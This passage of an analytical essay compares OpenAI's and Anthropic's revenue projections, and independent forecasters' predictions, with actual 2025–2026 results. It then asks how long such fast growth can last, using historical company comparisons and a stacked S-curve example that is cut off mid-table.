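A March 2026 review of the essay's predictions, for which Claude did the analysis at a user's request, called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. It compared his $100 billion with a best figure of $60 billion. No single AI company was near $60 billion then, so the figure probably combined OpenAI and Anthropic, which together were at about $55 billion by the end of that month. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two didn't seem so bad, especially since it wasn't yet April. The reviewer agreed that the grade was a bit harsh and softened the wording.

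The reader was right about that comparison, since the pair nearly doubled their revenue over the next four months. When revenue grows fourfold a year, a shortfall of a factor of two is a delay of only six months. But the defence is weaker for the forecast Aschenbrenner actually made. Microsoft was probably short by a factor of 2.2 in mid-2026, and the gap was widening because its AI revenue was growing more slowly than he assumed. After another year at those rates, his trend would be at $400 billion and Microsoft at $100 billion.

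The shortfall hasn't reduced spending so far. Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in AI, and Microsoft about $175 billion. Aschenbrenner expected budgets this large only after the $100 billion milestone, but they came before it. This fits his description of a boom in which investment outpaces revenue, but the companies also stand to lose more if sales disappoint. Amazon's investment had already pushed its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, to minus $42.4 billion over twelve months.

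Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Losing* argues that the large cloud companies publish only vague run rates because their returns have been poor, and that they need at least $2 trillion of new revenue by 2030. The complaint about vagueness is fair, and a run rate doesn't measure profit. Still, Microsoft and Amazon report that their AI revenue is at least doubling each year, and Microsoft says it has more demand than it can serve.

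A better reason for doubt is that much of the future demand depends on OpenAI. The value of Microsoft's signed contracts for services it has yet to deliver rose 84% in a year, to $678 billion, but only 25% excluding OpenAI's contracts. This implies that OpenAI alone has promised to pay Microsoft more than $200 billion, most of which OpenAI has yet to earn or raise.

### Early forecasts from inside OpenAI

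OpenAI itself originally expected sales of $200 million in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE, which cites Reuters. ChatGPT alone brought in $700 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willison (2024), so total sales were at least 3.5 times the forecast. OpenAI made the forecast before it knew how many people would pay for ChatGPT.

In February 2024, people with knowledge of OpenAI's finances told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the company believed it could "more than double" its $2 billion run rate in 2025. The statement was true, but OpenAI had already tripled its run rate to about $6 billion before 2025 began, and it ended that year at over $20 billion, ten times the February 2024 figure. Aschenbrenner's trend was about a third too high for the end of 2025.

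By September 2024, OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion in sales for the year, which matches the figure the press later reported. That forecast was much easier to make because two-thirds of the year was already over.

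## How accurate were the companies' projections to investors?

In 2025, OpenAI projected $13 billion of revenue for the year and took in $13.1 billion. Anthropic projected $2 billion, or $4 billion if things went well, and took in $4.59 billion. OpenAI is now slightly ahead of the 2026 plan it made in 2025, but far behind the year-end forecast it gave investors in October 2026. Anthropic took in almost as much in the first nine months of 2026 as it had optimistically projected for all of 2027.

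### OpenAI's projections

The table gives OpenAI's projections of revenue for whole calendar years, by the date it made them.

| Projection made | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | – | – | $100 billion | – |
| By April 2025 | – | – | – | – | $125 billion | – |
| Mid-2025 | $13 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion | $100 billion | – | about $200 billion |
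| November 2025 | about $15 billion | – | about $90 billion | – | – | – |
| February 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | over $280 billion |
| September 2026 | – | $36 billion | – | – | – | $350 billion |
| Outcome | $13.1 billion | about $35 billion (estimate) | – | – | – | – |

The mid-2025 figures for 2025 and 2030 come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that summer, which Smith (2025) describes in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*. For the years between, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* gives projected growth of 2.3-fold in 2026, 2-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028. Starting from $13 billion in 2025, these rates give $96 billion for 2028, close to the $100 billion that OpenAI projected. The 2026 forecasts for 2030 come from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Forecasts Its Revenue Will Top $280 Billion In 2030* and CNA's *OpenAI forecasts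 cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*.

OpenAI moved up the year it expected to reach $100 billion in annual revenue from 2029 to 2028, and then to 2027 in Altman's public remarks in autumn 2025. Around the same time, it raised its revenue projection for 2027 from $60 billion to about $90 billion.

Better results in 2025 don't explain such a large increase. Altman had told investors that the year's revenue would be about 15% above the mid-year forecast, according to a Barclays analysis described in *AI Spending Boom Shows No Signs of Slowing, Barclays Says* (zhangxinyue, 2025). That would have been about $15 billion. PitchBook gives the actual figure as $13.1 billion, so unless Altman was counting something else, the mid-year forecast was more accurate than the update he gave with less than two months of the year left.

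A commitment from SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, also made the $13 billion forecast easier to meet. SoftBank had promised to buy $3 billion of OpenAI's products a year starting in 2025, which was nearly a quarter of the forecast revenue. The Information thought in mid-2025 that OpenAI could reach its goal without this money.

### Testing the projection for 2026

OpenAI's 2025 plan implied revenue of $29.9 billion for 2026 ($13 billion × 2.3). Most figures reported in late 2026 are run rates, so comparing them with the plan requires converting its revenue for the year into a run rate for the end of December.

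Suppose the run rate also grew 2.3-fold over the year, at a steady pace. The year's revenue would then be this share of the year-end run rate:

(1 − 1/2.3) / ln 2.3 = 0.565 / 0.833 = 68%

Dividing $29.9 billion by 0.68 gives a year-end run rate of about $44 billion. Dividing that by 2.3 gives a run rate of about $19 billion at the start of the year, slightly below the roughly $20 billion OpenAI actually had. Starting from $20 billion, the company would need a little less growth to earn the same total and would end the year at about $43 billion.

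OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, 14% above the $44 billion its plan implied for the end of December. Its revenue for the year is on course to reach about $35 billion, 17% more than planned. Revenue is further ahead of plan than the run rate because the run rate reached $50 billion by September and stayed there, whereas a company growing steadily would have approached its year-end level only in December.

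The comparison may slightly understate how well OpenAI did. Until about April 2026, Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of the revenue from selling OpenAI's models to Microsoft's cloud customers, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. The two companies then changed their agreement, but OpenAI's 2025 plan presumably counted on a full year of these payments.

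### Missed targets in a year that beat the plan

OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 as Anthropic gained business customers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. ChatGPT had also missed OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

Reports that OpenAI missed these targets and reports that it beat the 2025 plan it had given investors a year earlier can both be true, because OpenAI had raised its expectations in between. A company that expects $90 billion in 2027 needs a much better 2026 than one that expects $60 billion.

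OpenAI's forecast of October 2026 was much worse. During talks over a funding round, it told investors that its run rate would reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, as Dina reports from Bloomberg. Friar, the finance chief, had put the run rate's growth over the third quarter at 70%, so a forecast of 40% growth over the next three months may have seemed cautious. But the run rate didn't grow in October or November, so it would have to grow 40% in December alone to reach $70 billion.

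*오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had expected. In response, OpenAI pointed to its advertising business, which had reached a run rate of $3 billion, about 6% of the company's total.

The September forecast of $36 billion for the whole of 2026 is proving more accurate, mainly because OpenAI had already earned most of that revenue by then, which made the annual total much easier to forecast than December's run rate. OpenAI needs $13.6 billion in the fourth quarter to meet the forecast and will probably get about $12.5 billion, which would leave the year's total 3% short.

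Both of OpenAI's large misses followed a period of fast growth, when recent months made an optimistic forecast look reasonable. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they are a reason to be careful with the newest projection, $105 billion by 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) calls the figure unverified and notes that nobody has said whether it means revenue for 2027 or a run rate. It would be three times the 2026 total if it means revenue for the year, and about twice November's run rate if it means the run rate at the end of 2027.

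The run rate is the more plausible reading, because the higher reading fits badly with OpenAI's September plan, which has cumulative revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting $36 billion for 2026, $105 billion for 2027 and $350 billion for 2030 leaves $349 billion for 2028 and 2029 together. Growth would have to drop sharply in 2028 and then speed up again, which would be odd for a company to plan.

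### Anthropic's projections

| Projection made | Period | Projected revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, base case | 2025 | $2 billion | $4.59 billion |
| Early 2025, optimistic case | 2025 | $4 billion | $4.59 billion |
| Early 2025, optimistic case | 2027 | about $35 billion | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Around the start of 2026 | 2026 | at most $18 billion | $33.2 billion in the first nine months |
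| Mid-2026 | April–June 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion |

Anthropic's 2025 revenue was 2.3 times its base-case projection and 15% above its optimistic one. Its 2026 revenue is on course to reach about $53 billion, nearly three times its highest projection for that year. Its run rate passed $35 billion, its optimistic projection for 2027 revenue, in the spring of 2026, and its recognised revenue for 2026 must have passed that figure in October.

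OpenAI and Anthropic's optimistic projections added up to $85 billion in revenue for 2027, according to The Information. The companies are on course to pass that total a year early, with about $88 billion in 2026. Anthropic's part of the projection was reportedly $35 billion, which left about $50 billion for OpenAI. Instead, Anthropic will probably earn about $53 billion in 2026 and OpenAI about $35 billion.

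Anthropic was also too cautious about its costs. In 2025 it expected to use up cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and to break even in 2028, according to Smith. But in the first half of 2026, its operations brought in more cash than they used. According to PitchBook, Anthropic had told investors to expect an operating profit of about $559 million in the second quarter. It made $974 million, then returned to a loss in the third quarter.

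OpenAI's revenue plan for 2026 was roughly right, but the company probably planned for far too little spending. Its mid-2025 documents projected that its cash burn (spending minus income) would be 57% of revenue in 2026, or about $17 billion. By July 2026, the company's own projection was about $27 billion according to PitchBook, or $45 billion according to the unverified figures in EconoTimes. These sources may define cash burn differently, but the increase is too large for definitions to explain all of it.

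Projections for Anthropic's later years are harder to attribute to the company. TechSpot's *Anthropic is heading toward the largest IPO ever* (2026) reported that in August 2026, investors expected Anthropic's run rate to reach $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of the year. To reach that range from $81 billion at the end of October, the run rate would have to grow by 11% to 22% a month. It grew by 14% in October.

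Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, reports the revenue forecast that Wall Street was using to value Anthropic. Whether it came from Anthropic or from the people valuing the company, the forecast assumes that growth will slow sharply. Revenue would grow about 1.9-fold a year, from $53 billion in 2026 to $195 billion in 2028, after growing more than elevenfold in 2026.

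### What is a projection evidence of?

A company raising money has a reason to exaggerate its forecasts, because investors who believe a higher forecast will pay more for the same shares. But it will need those investors again, which is a reason not to exaggerate too much. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in the autumn of 2026, then settled for $15 billion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Nairametrics attributes the reduction to general worry about spending on AI infrastructure. The confusion over OpenAI's run rate, which came to light during the talks, is unlikely to have helped.

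Anthropic's managers seem to have been surprised by the company's growth. They might have made the projections low on purpose so that Anthropic could beat them. That could explain a cautious base case, but it doesn't explain well why the optimistic case also proved too low, since an optimistic case is meant to show investors how well things could go. Anthropic also paid high prices for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. If it had privately expected so much demand, it would probably have signed cheaper long-term contracts earlier.

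Projections are decent evidence of what a company's managers expect, or at least of what they are willing to defend to people who will check, but much weaker evidence of what will happen. Anthropic's projection for a single year was wrong by a factor of nearly three, even though the company knew its customers, its prices and its unreleased models.

Spending commitments are better evidence than slides, because a company loses money if it signs for compute it can't use. Bloomberg reported that Friar worried OpenAI might be unable to pay for its future computing if sales didn't grow fast enough. But OpenAI's commitments also depend on how much investors will lend or give it. Its September plan calls for spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure by the end of 2030, slightly more than the $840 billion it expects to earn from 2026 to 2030. A plan like this requires confidence in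 revenue after 2030, in investors, or both.

### Growth that slows every year

OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.5-fold in 2025. The company's mid-2025 plan projected that growth would slow to 1.6-fold by 2028 and then to about 1.4-fold a year, with revenue reaching $200 billion in 2030. Later revisions raised the revenue projections but still showed growth slowing. Going from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 requires average growth of 1.77-fold a year. At that constant rate, revenue from 2027 to 2029 would total $374 billion. OpenAI's cumulative figure implies $454 billion for the same period, so the plan must have faster growth at the start and slower growth at the end.

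Slowing revenue growth is compatible with short timelines. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 also has growth slowing up to the year AI automates research, but much more gradually than in OpenAI's projection. It puts OpenBrain's 2027 revenue at $140 billion, well above the $60 billion and later $90 billion that OpenAI projected for itself.

By Epoch AI's method, OpenAI's revenue projections require little automation. Epoch estimates very roughly that work people could do remotely accounts for about 20% of the world's $110 trillion annual output, or $22 trillion. If AI made that work 10% more productive and OpenAI kept a tenth of the gain, OpenAI would earn $220 billion a year. On the same assumptions, the $100 billion it projected for 2028 requires a productivity gain of less than 5%, and the $350 billion it now projects for 2030 about 16%.

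If AI instead did half of all remote work, and OpenAI kept a tenth of the value of that half, it would earn $1.1 trillion a year. The one-tenth share is a guess, and competition could push it much lower. AI companies might automate a great deal of work but have to charge little more than the cost of running the chips. OpenAI told investors that it expected $50 billion of its 2028 revenue to come directly from ChatGPT, which Epoch AI compares to 210 million subscriptions at the price of ChatGPT Plus. This suggests that OpenAI expected to sell a very popular product to people who still have jobs, rather than to automate all work at very low prices.

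### Do companies leave extreme outcomes out?

Someone who expects AI to automate research soon could reply that investor documents are poor evidence about whether it will. A finance department might leave out such an outcome because it can't quantify it, or because investors would find it absurd.

Companies do tell investors about extreme outcomes. Anthropic's prospectus spends 94 of its 335 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). This is only weak evidence against the reply, because companies list risks, even unlikely ones, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a list of risks gives no probabilities or dates.

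OpenAI's compute budget is a better test. According to zhangxinyue's account of the Barclays analysis, OpenAI was preparing for a possible breakthrough in "recursive self-improvement" (AI improving itself without human help) around 2027 or 2028. It had set aside roughly $43 billion of compute, which it could otherwise have sold to customers, for the surge in demand that might follow. The analysis appeared in November 2025, so investors could read about automated research alongside the revenue projections.

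The same budget suggests that OpenAI considered this outcome possible but didn't build its finances around it. The $43 billion was less than a tenth of the more than $450 billion it planned to spend on compute from 2024 to 2030. It expected compute spending to peak at about $110 billion in 2028 and then decline. A company that expected AI to start improving itself in 2027 or 2028 would probably want much more compute in 2029, since each chip could then do the work of a researcher. OpenAI has raised its spending plans since then, so they may no longer include a peak in 2028.

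Altman also made such claims in public. Ma (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* that when an investor hosting a podcast asked how OpenAI could afford its commitments, Altman listed the automation of science among the company's bets, along with ChatGPT, cloud services and a consumer device. If he was willing to say this publicly to an investor, embarrassment is a poor explanation for its absence from the revenue forecasts.

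A weaker form of the reply is more convincing. A forecast usually describes one fairly likely path. Managers who saw a 25% chance of automated research by 2028 could honestly send investors a forecast in which it doesn't happen, and add a reserve of compute in case it does. OpenAI's documents look much like this. They are evidence against the idea that its managers thought automated research by 2028 was more likely than not and planned their finances accordingly, but we can't tell from them whether the managers saw a one-in-four chance or almost none.

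## How well did independent forecasters do?

Independent forecasters expected much less revenue than the AI companies went on to earn. In a survey at the end of 2024, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI a year later was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Half of the people surveyed expected human-level AI by 2030, so general scepticism about AI doesn't explain the low forecasts.

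### The survey of forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. It had 421 respondents, who could skip any question (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The organisers recruited them through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about AI, also advertised the survey (Jonas_, *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday*).

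The respondents were people who already followed AI closely. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in the field, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected AI to be able to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

For the revenue question, forecasters predicted "the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues" by December 31, 2025. The organisers left out Google, Microsoft and other large companies because it is hard to separate their AI revenue from the rest. xAI later acquired the social network X, so the organisers counted only an estimate of xAI's AI revenue.

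The survey also asked about public concern and five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. OpenAI announced a strong new model, o3, while the survey was open, which changed some of the starting scores.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
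| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined run rate of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | Under 0.5% | 2% | 0.6% |

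Forecasters were also too confident on the revenue question. Of the 317 people who answered it, 111 gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of those ranges did. This was the lowest share for the seven questions in the table, followed by Cybench at 70%.

### Why the revenue forecasts were too low

Some respondents may have confused the run rate with revenue for the whole year. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $17.7 billion during 2025, so $16 billion would have been a good forecast of full-year revenue. Epoch AI doubts that this confusion explains much of the error. The survey listed the companies' past run rates, and anyone who multiplied those by an expected growth rate would have forecast a run rate, even if they mistook it for full-year revenue. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant the run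 rate and only two clearly meant the full year.

The starting figure was also out of date. OpenAI's part of the $4.7 billion was its run rate in August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the starting figure. If respondents took $4.7 billion as the year-end total, the same multiple applied to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which removes nearly half of the error in proportional terms. But the survey gave August as the date, and respondents who noticed it were forecasting 3.4-fold growth over 16 months, which is 2.5-fold a year. Applying that rate to $6.4 billion also gives $16 billion, so a newer figure wouldn't have helped them.

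Respondents must also have expected growth to slow. The survey showed OpenAI's run rate rising from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion eight months later, and Anthropic's from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. If both had kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would have reached $18 billion by the end of 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion. Adding xAI's $100 million gives a total of nearly $25 billion, which is much closer to the outcome than the median forecast.

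Expecting a slowdown was reasonable, because companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger and OpenAI's run rate had risen only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024. But combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than even the simple extrapolation implied. At that speed, the companies passed $16 billion around the start of August, about five months before the date in the question.

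### Were forecasters too high on benchmarks?

The median forecast was clearly too high on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. It was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and too low on the other two.

Several other forecasters did miss in both directions. AI 2027 predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project. A handful of people also answered one version of the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their forecasts were 90.2% for SWE-bench Verified and 59.8% for FrontierMath, both too high, and $20.6 billion for revenue, a third too low.

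Other experts' benchmark forecasts have also been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of difficult coding problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from results published soon afterwards that this was probably a substantial underestimate.

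Forecasters who overestimated benchmark scores often had a plausible argument for fast progress. Some expected high SWE-bench Verified scores because companies train their models to do well on it, and because test scores tend to rise quickly once models can solve a fair share of the problems. The announcement of o3 also made a large jump look normal. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before the announcement, and about 10% above it afterwards. Nothing comparable happened to revenue during the survey, so respondents had no dramatic new figure to extrapolate from.

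A benchmark score also has a maximum, so a forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified could have been too low by at most 12 points. There was no such limit on how far revenue could exceed $16 billion.

Small improvements in a model can also lead to large increases in sales. Suppose an agent has to get 20 steps right in a row to finish a job. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes 36% of jobs. At 98%, it finishes 67%. A test of single steps would show a gain of three points, but customers would get nearly twice as many finished jobs and might buy far more. This may be part of what happened with coding agents, though the survey can't show whether it was. This effect would explain how someone could forecast benchmark scores correctly and still badly underestimate revenue.

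### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey despite greatly underestimating revenue. She predicted a combined run rate of about $17 billion, only slightly above the median forecast. When she reviewed her answers a year later, she judged that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. FrontierMath was the main exception among the benchmarks, because she had answered a week before o3 was announced.

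Cotra at first attributed her revenue error to misreading the question as asking for the year's total. She then realised that she had probably multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading wouldn't have changed her answer. She also suspected that the starting figure, which she remembered as $4.5 billion, was too low. Her forecast was about 3.8 times that figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion, roughly 20% below the outcome.

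Cotra's median prediction for the same three companies was a run rate of $110 billion in December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had probably passed $110 billion by early September, and were at about $131 billion at the end of October, 19% above her median. Subtracting Anthropic's cloud fees, even at the larger estimate of 17%, would leave them at about $117 billion.

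She described her $110 billion forecast as about a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from. Fivefold growth would have given about $150 billion, and the companies could end the year near that figure. If OpenAI stays at $50 billion and Anthropic grows by 14% a month in November and December, as it did in October, their total will be about $155 billion.

### Other forecasts for 2026

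AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, which closed on January 25, 2026. It again covered benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and added questions about how much AI speeds up people's work. The organisers don't seem to have published a median revenue forecast, so Cotra's forecast is the best available guide to what this group expected.

People in the AI industry also underestimated OpenAI's revenue. Attendees at the Cerebral Valley AI conference gave a median forecast of $30 billion for its run rate at the end of 2026, according to The Verge. One month before that date, the run rate was already $50 billion. The attendees were hardly AI sceptics either, since their most common answer for when an independent panel would declare that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence was 2030.

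In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Timothy B. Lee gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both meet their revenue goals for the year. He seems to have been right, since Anthropic passed its highest projection for 2026 in July and OpenAI should have passed its planned revenue in November. But his forecast didn't address how far either company would exceed its goal, and Anthropic is on course to earn nearly three times its goal.

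### FutureSearch's forecast for OpenAI

In May 2025, FutureSearch's median forecast for OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 was $39 billion, a little below OpenAI's reported projection of $44 billion.

FutureSearch started from an estimated run rate of $8 billion in March 2025, growing about threefold a year. It divided the business into consumer subscriptions, business subscriptions, agents and the API, and compared the growth of the subscriptions with that of companies such as Netflix, Oracle and Salesforce when they were of similar size. It then described three outcomes:

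- **$11 billion (10th percentile):** Microsoft competes directly with OpenAI, more researchers leave, and a shortage of data centres limits sales. Revenue peaks in 2026 and may then fall.
- **$39 billion (median):** OpenAI keeps its lead, but competition slows its growth. Few agents can fully replace a worker.
- **$70 billion (90th percentile):** OpenAI is first to sell agents that replace people in customer service, software engineering and research.

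In the median case, business subscriptions bring in $9 billion, the API $5 billion and agents $3.7 billion. Most of the agent revenue comes from 1.1 million people who pay $200 a month for research assistants. FutureSearch assumed no sales of AI software engineers. Consumers supply most of the rest, but if all 62 million subscribers paid $20 a month, more than $6 billion of the total would be unexplained, so many of them would have to buy more expensive plans to make up the difference.

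OpenAI's revenue passed $39 billion by August 2026, about ten months earlier than FutureSearch's median forecast. That forecast implied growth of about twofold a year from March 2025, but revenue grew about threefold a year until that August. FutureSearch's forecast range has held up better. At $50 billion in November, OpenAI's revenue was still well inside the range and would have to grow by 40% in seven months to reach the top of it.

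FutureSearch was right that Anthropic would be a particular threat to OpenAI in coding. But OpenAI grew faster than expected, because demand for AI rose so much that both companies could expand. FutureSearch replaced the forecast in June 2026.

### Did people with short timelines predict more revenue?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people with short timelines forecast higher revenue than people with long ones. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, but reported the results only for benchmarks. Those with the shorter timelines tended to forecast higher scores, for example on FrontierMath.

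The two groups were about equally accurate on the benchmarks. The average accuracy score was –0.014 among people with the earlier dates and 0.059 among the rest. Individual scores ran from about –6 to 2, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). These scores do not show which group forecast more revenue.

*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the organisers' forum summary of the survey, says they divided answers by timelines but gives no effect size for revenue. Binksmith and colleagues say only that most of the survey's indicators correlate positively with one another. People who expected high benchmark scores may therefore have expected more revenue too. People with short timelines expected higher benchmark scores, so a link between timelines and revenue forecasts is plausible, but these correlations are too loose to establish it.

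The raw answers could probably settle part of the question. If half of the 317 people who forecast revenue expected human-level AI by 2030, as in the whole sample, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between the two halves' forecasts. The survey would be much less useful for studying long timelines, because only about a tenth of respondents expected human-level AI after 2040, which would be roughly 30 of those who forecast revenue.

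Comparisons between small groups suggest that any difference between forecasters with shorter timelines and others was modest. In February 2025, nine forecasters from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team gave a median forecast of $18.2 billion in combined revenue on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025). Seven people who answered a public version of the question gave a median of $15.7 billion. The students may have had shorter timelines, but both medians were too low by at least $12 billion.

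The AI 2027 team, whose timelines were among the shortest, did better. Its forecast of $18 billion for the leading company alone exceeded the survey's median for three companies combined. But the team published in April 2025, when newer revenue figures were available. Although FutureSearch co-wrote parts of the scenario, its own median for OpenAI in mid-2027 was less than half the scenario's figure for OpenBrain.

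A weak link between timelines and revenue forecasts makes sense. Epoch AI points out that Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades, differs from Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project largely over how much benchmark progress matters, rather than how fast it will be. Similarly, someone with long timelines might expect coding agents to sell extremely well and still doubt that they will soon do research on their own. Cotra put the chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%, so her median revenue forecast mostly reflected what she expected without it.

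## How long can revenue keep growing this fast?

If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling every year, it would equal today's entire world economy by early 2033. Tripling must therefore end within about six years unless AI transforms the economy first. Other companies slowed much sooner. In October 2025, Epoch AI found no company that had gone from about $10 billion in yearly revenue to $100 billion in three years. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't done it yet either, but Anthropic could do it in two years.

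### Companies that passed $10 billion

Epoch AI made the comparison because OpenAI had projected revenue of $100 billion for 2028. It had no complete database of company revenues, so it asked three chatbots for candidates and spot-checked their answers. It focused on American companies of the past fifty years, which had similar markets and access to capital, and left out growth that came mainly from acquisitions.

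Four companies had grown from less than $1 billion in annual revenue to more than $10 billion within three years: Google, Uber, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy and the Covid vaccine maker Moderna. Of these, only Moderna clearly grew faster than OpenAI. Google later reached $100 billion, but none of the other three has passed $40 billion.

Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion took much longer. Seven American companies did it in about a decade or less. Tesla and Meta took seven years; Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight; Walmart took nine; and Google took ten. Their median growth was 1.3-fold a year. Outside America, TikTok's owner ByteDance did it in five years.

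Epoch AI picked these seven companies because they had reached $100 billion in revenue. Most companies with $10 billion never get there, so typical growth from that size is slower than 1.3-fold.

The averages also include some years of very fast growth. Nearly all of Nvidia's growth came in two years near the end of the period, when its revenue slightly more than doubled each year, starting from about $28 billion. Epoch AI found only two other companies whose revenue had more than doubled in a year after starting above $10 billion. Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere went from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices rose. Both companies' revenues levelled off and then fell over the next two years.

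### Is Anthropic about to break the record?

Epoch AI measures a company's revenue growth from the first year its revenue passes $10 billion, or from the year before if revenue was closer to $10 billion then. OpenAI and Anthropic both start in 2025. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion that year. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion, which is much closer to $10 billion than the roughly $53 billion it is on course to earn in 2026.

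| Company | Revenue in 2026 (estimate) | Growth needed for $100 billion in 2027 | In 2028 | In 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $53 billion | 1.9-fold | 1.4-fold a year | 1.2-fold a year |
| OpenAI | $35 billion | 2.9-fold | 1.7-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year |

Either company would reach $100 billion in annual revenue faster than ByteDance did, even if it took until 2029. Anthropic is very likely to beat ByteDance, since its revenue would reach $100 billion in 2027 if its sales that year averaged 23% above October's pace.

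OpenAI's revenue in 2027 would have to average twice its November pace to reach $100 billion, so 2028 is more realistic. In October 2025, Epoch AI thought even 2028 was unlikely, judging by history. Since then, OpenAI's yearly revenue has grown about 2.7-fold, which is faster than Nvidia, Gilead or Cheniere grew in their best years starting from more than $10 billion. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was still almost three times that of a year earlier.

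The historical comparison has therefore been a poor guide to these companies so far, and so have their own past trends. Before Anthropic overtook OpenAI, Epoch AI fitted a constant percentage growth rate to each company's run rate. This fitted the past data very well, with OpenAI growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, though there was some evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year in July 2025.

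At tenfold annual growth from $9 billion at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have reached $61 billion by the end of October 2026. At the sevenfold rate suggested by its apparent slowdown, it would have reached $46 billion. It actually reached $81 billion. OpenAI would have reached $61 billion by the end of November if it had stayed on trend, but it was at $50 billion. Assuming that Anthropic's growth had slowed would have made the forecast less accurate, which is a reason for caution about the slowdown that appeared in late 2026.

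### Stacked S-curves

Sales of a successful product usually follow an S-curve. They grow slowly while few people know about the product, then quickly, then slowly again once most people who want it have it. Long periods of fast growth are often several stacked S-curves. This could happen in AI if each new ability opened a larger market before the previous one filled up.

Suppose, using invented figures, that chatbots can earn $30 billion a year, coding agents $300 billion and agents for other office work $3 trillion. A new market opens every two years, and each earns 10% of its maximum in its first year, 50% in its second, 90% in its third and 100% in its fourth.

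| Year | Chatbots | Coding agents | Office agents | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | – | – | 3 | – |
| 2 | 15 | – | – | 15 | 5-fold |
| 3 | 27 | 30 | – | 57 | 3.8-fold |
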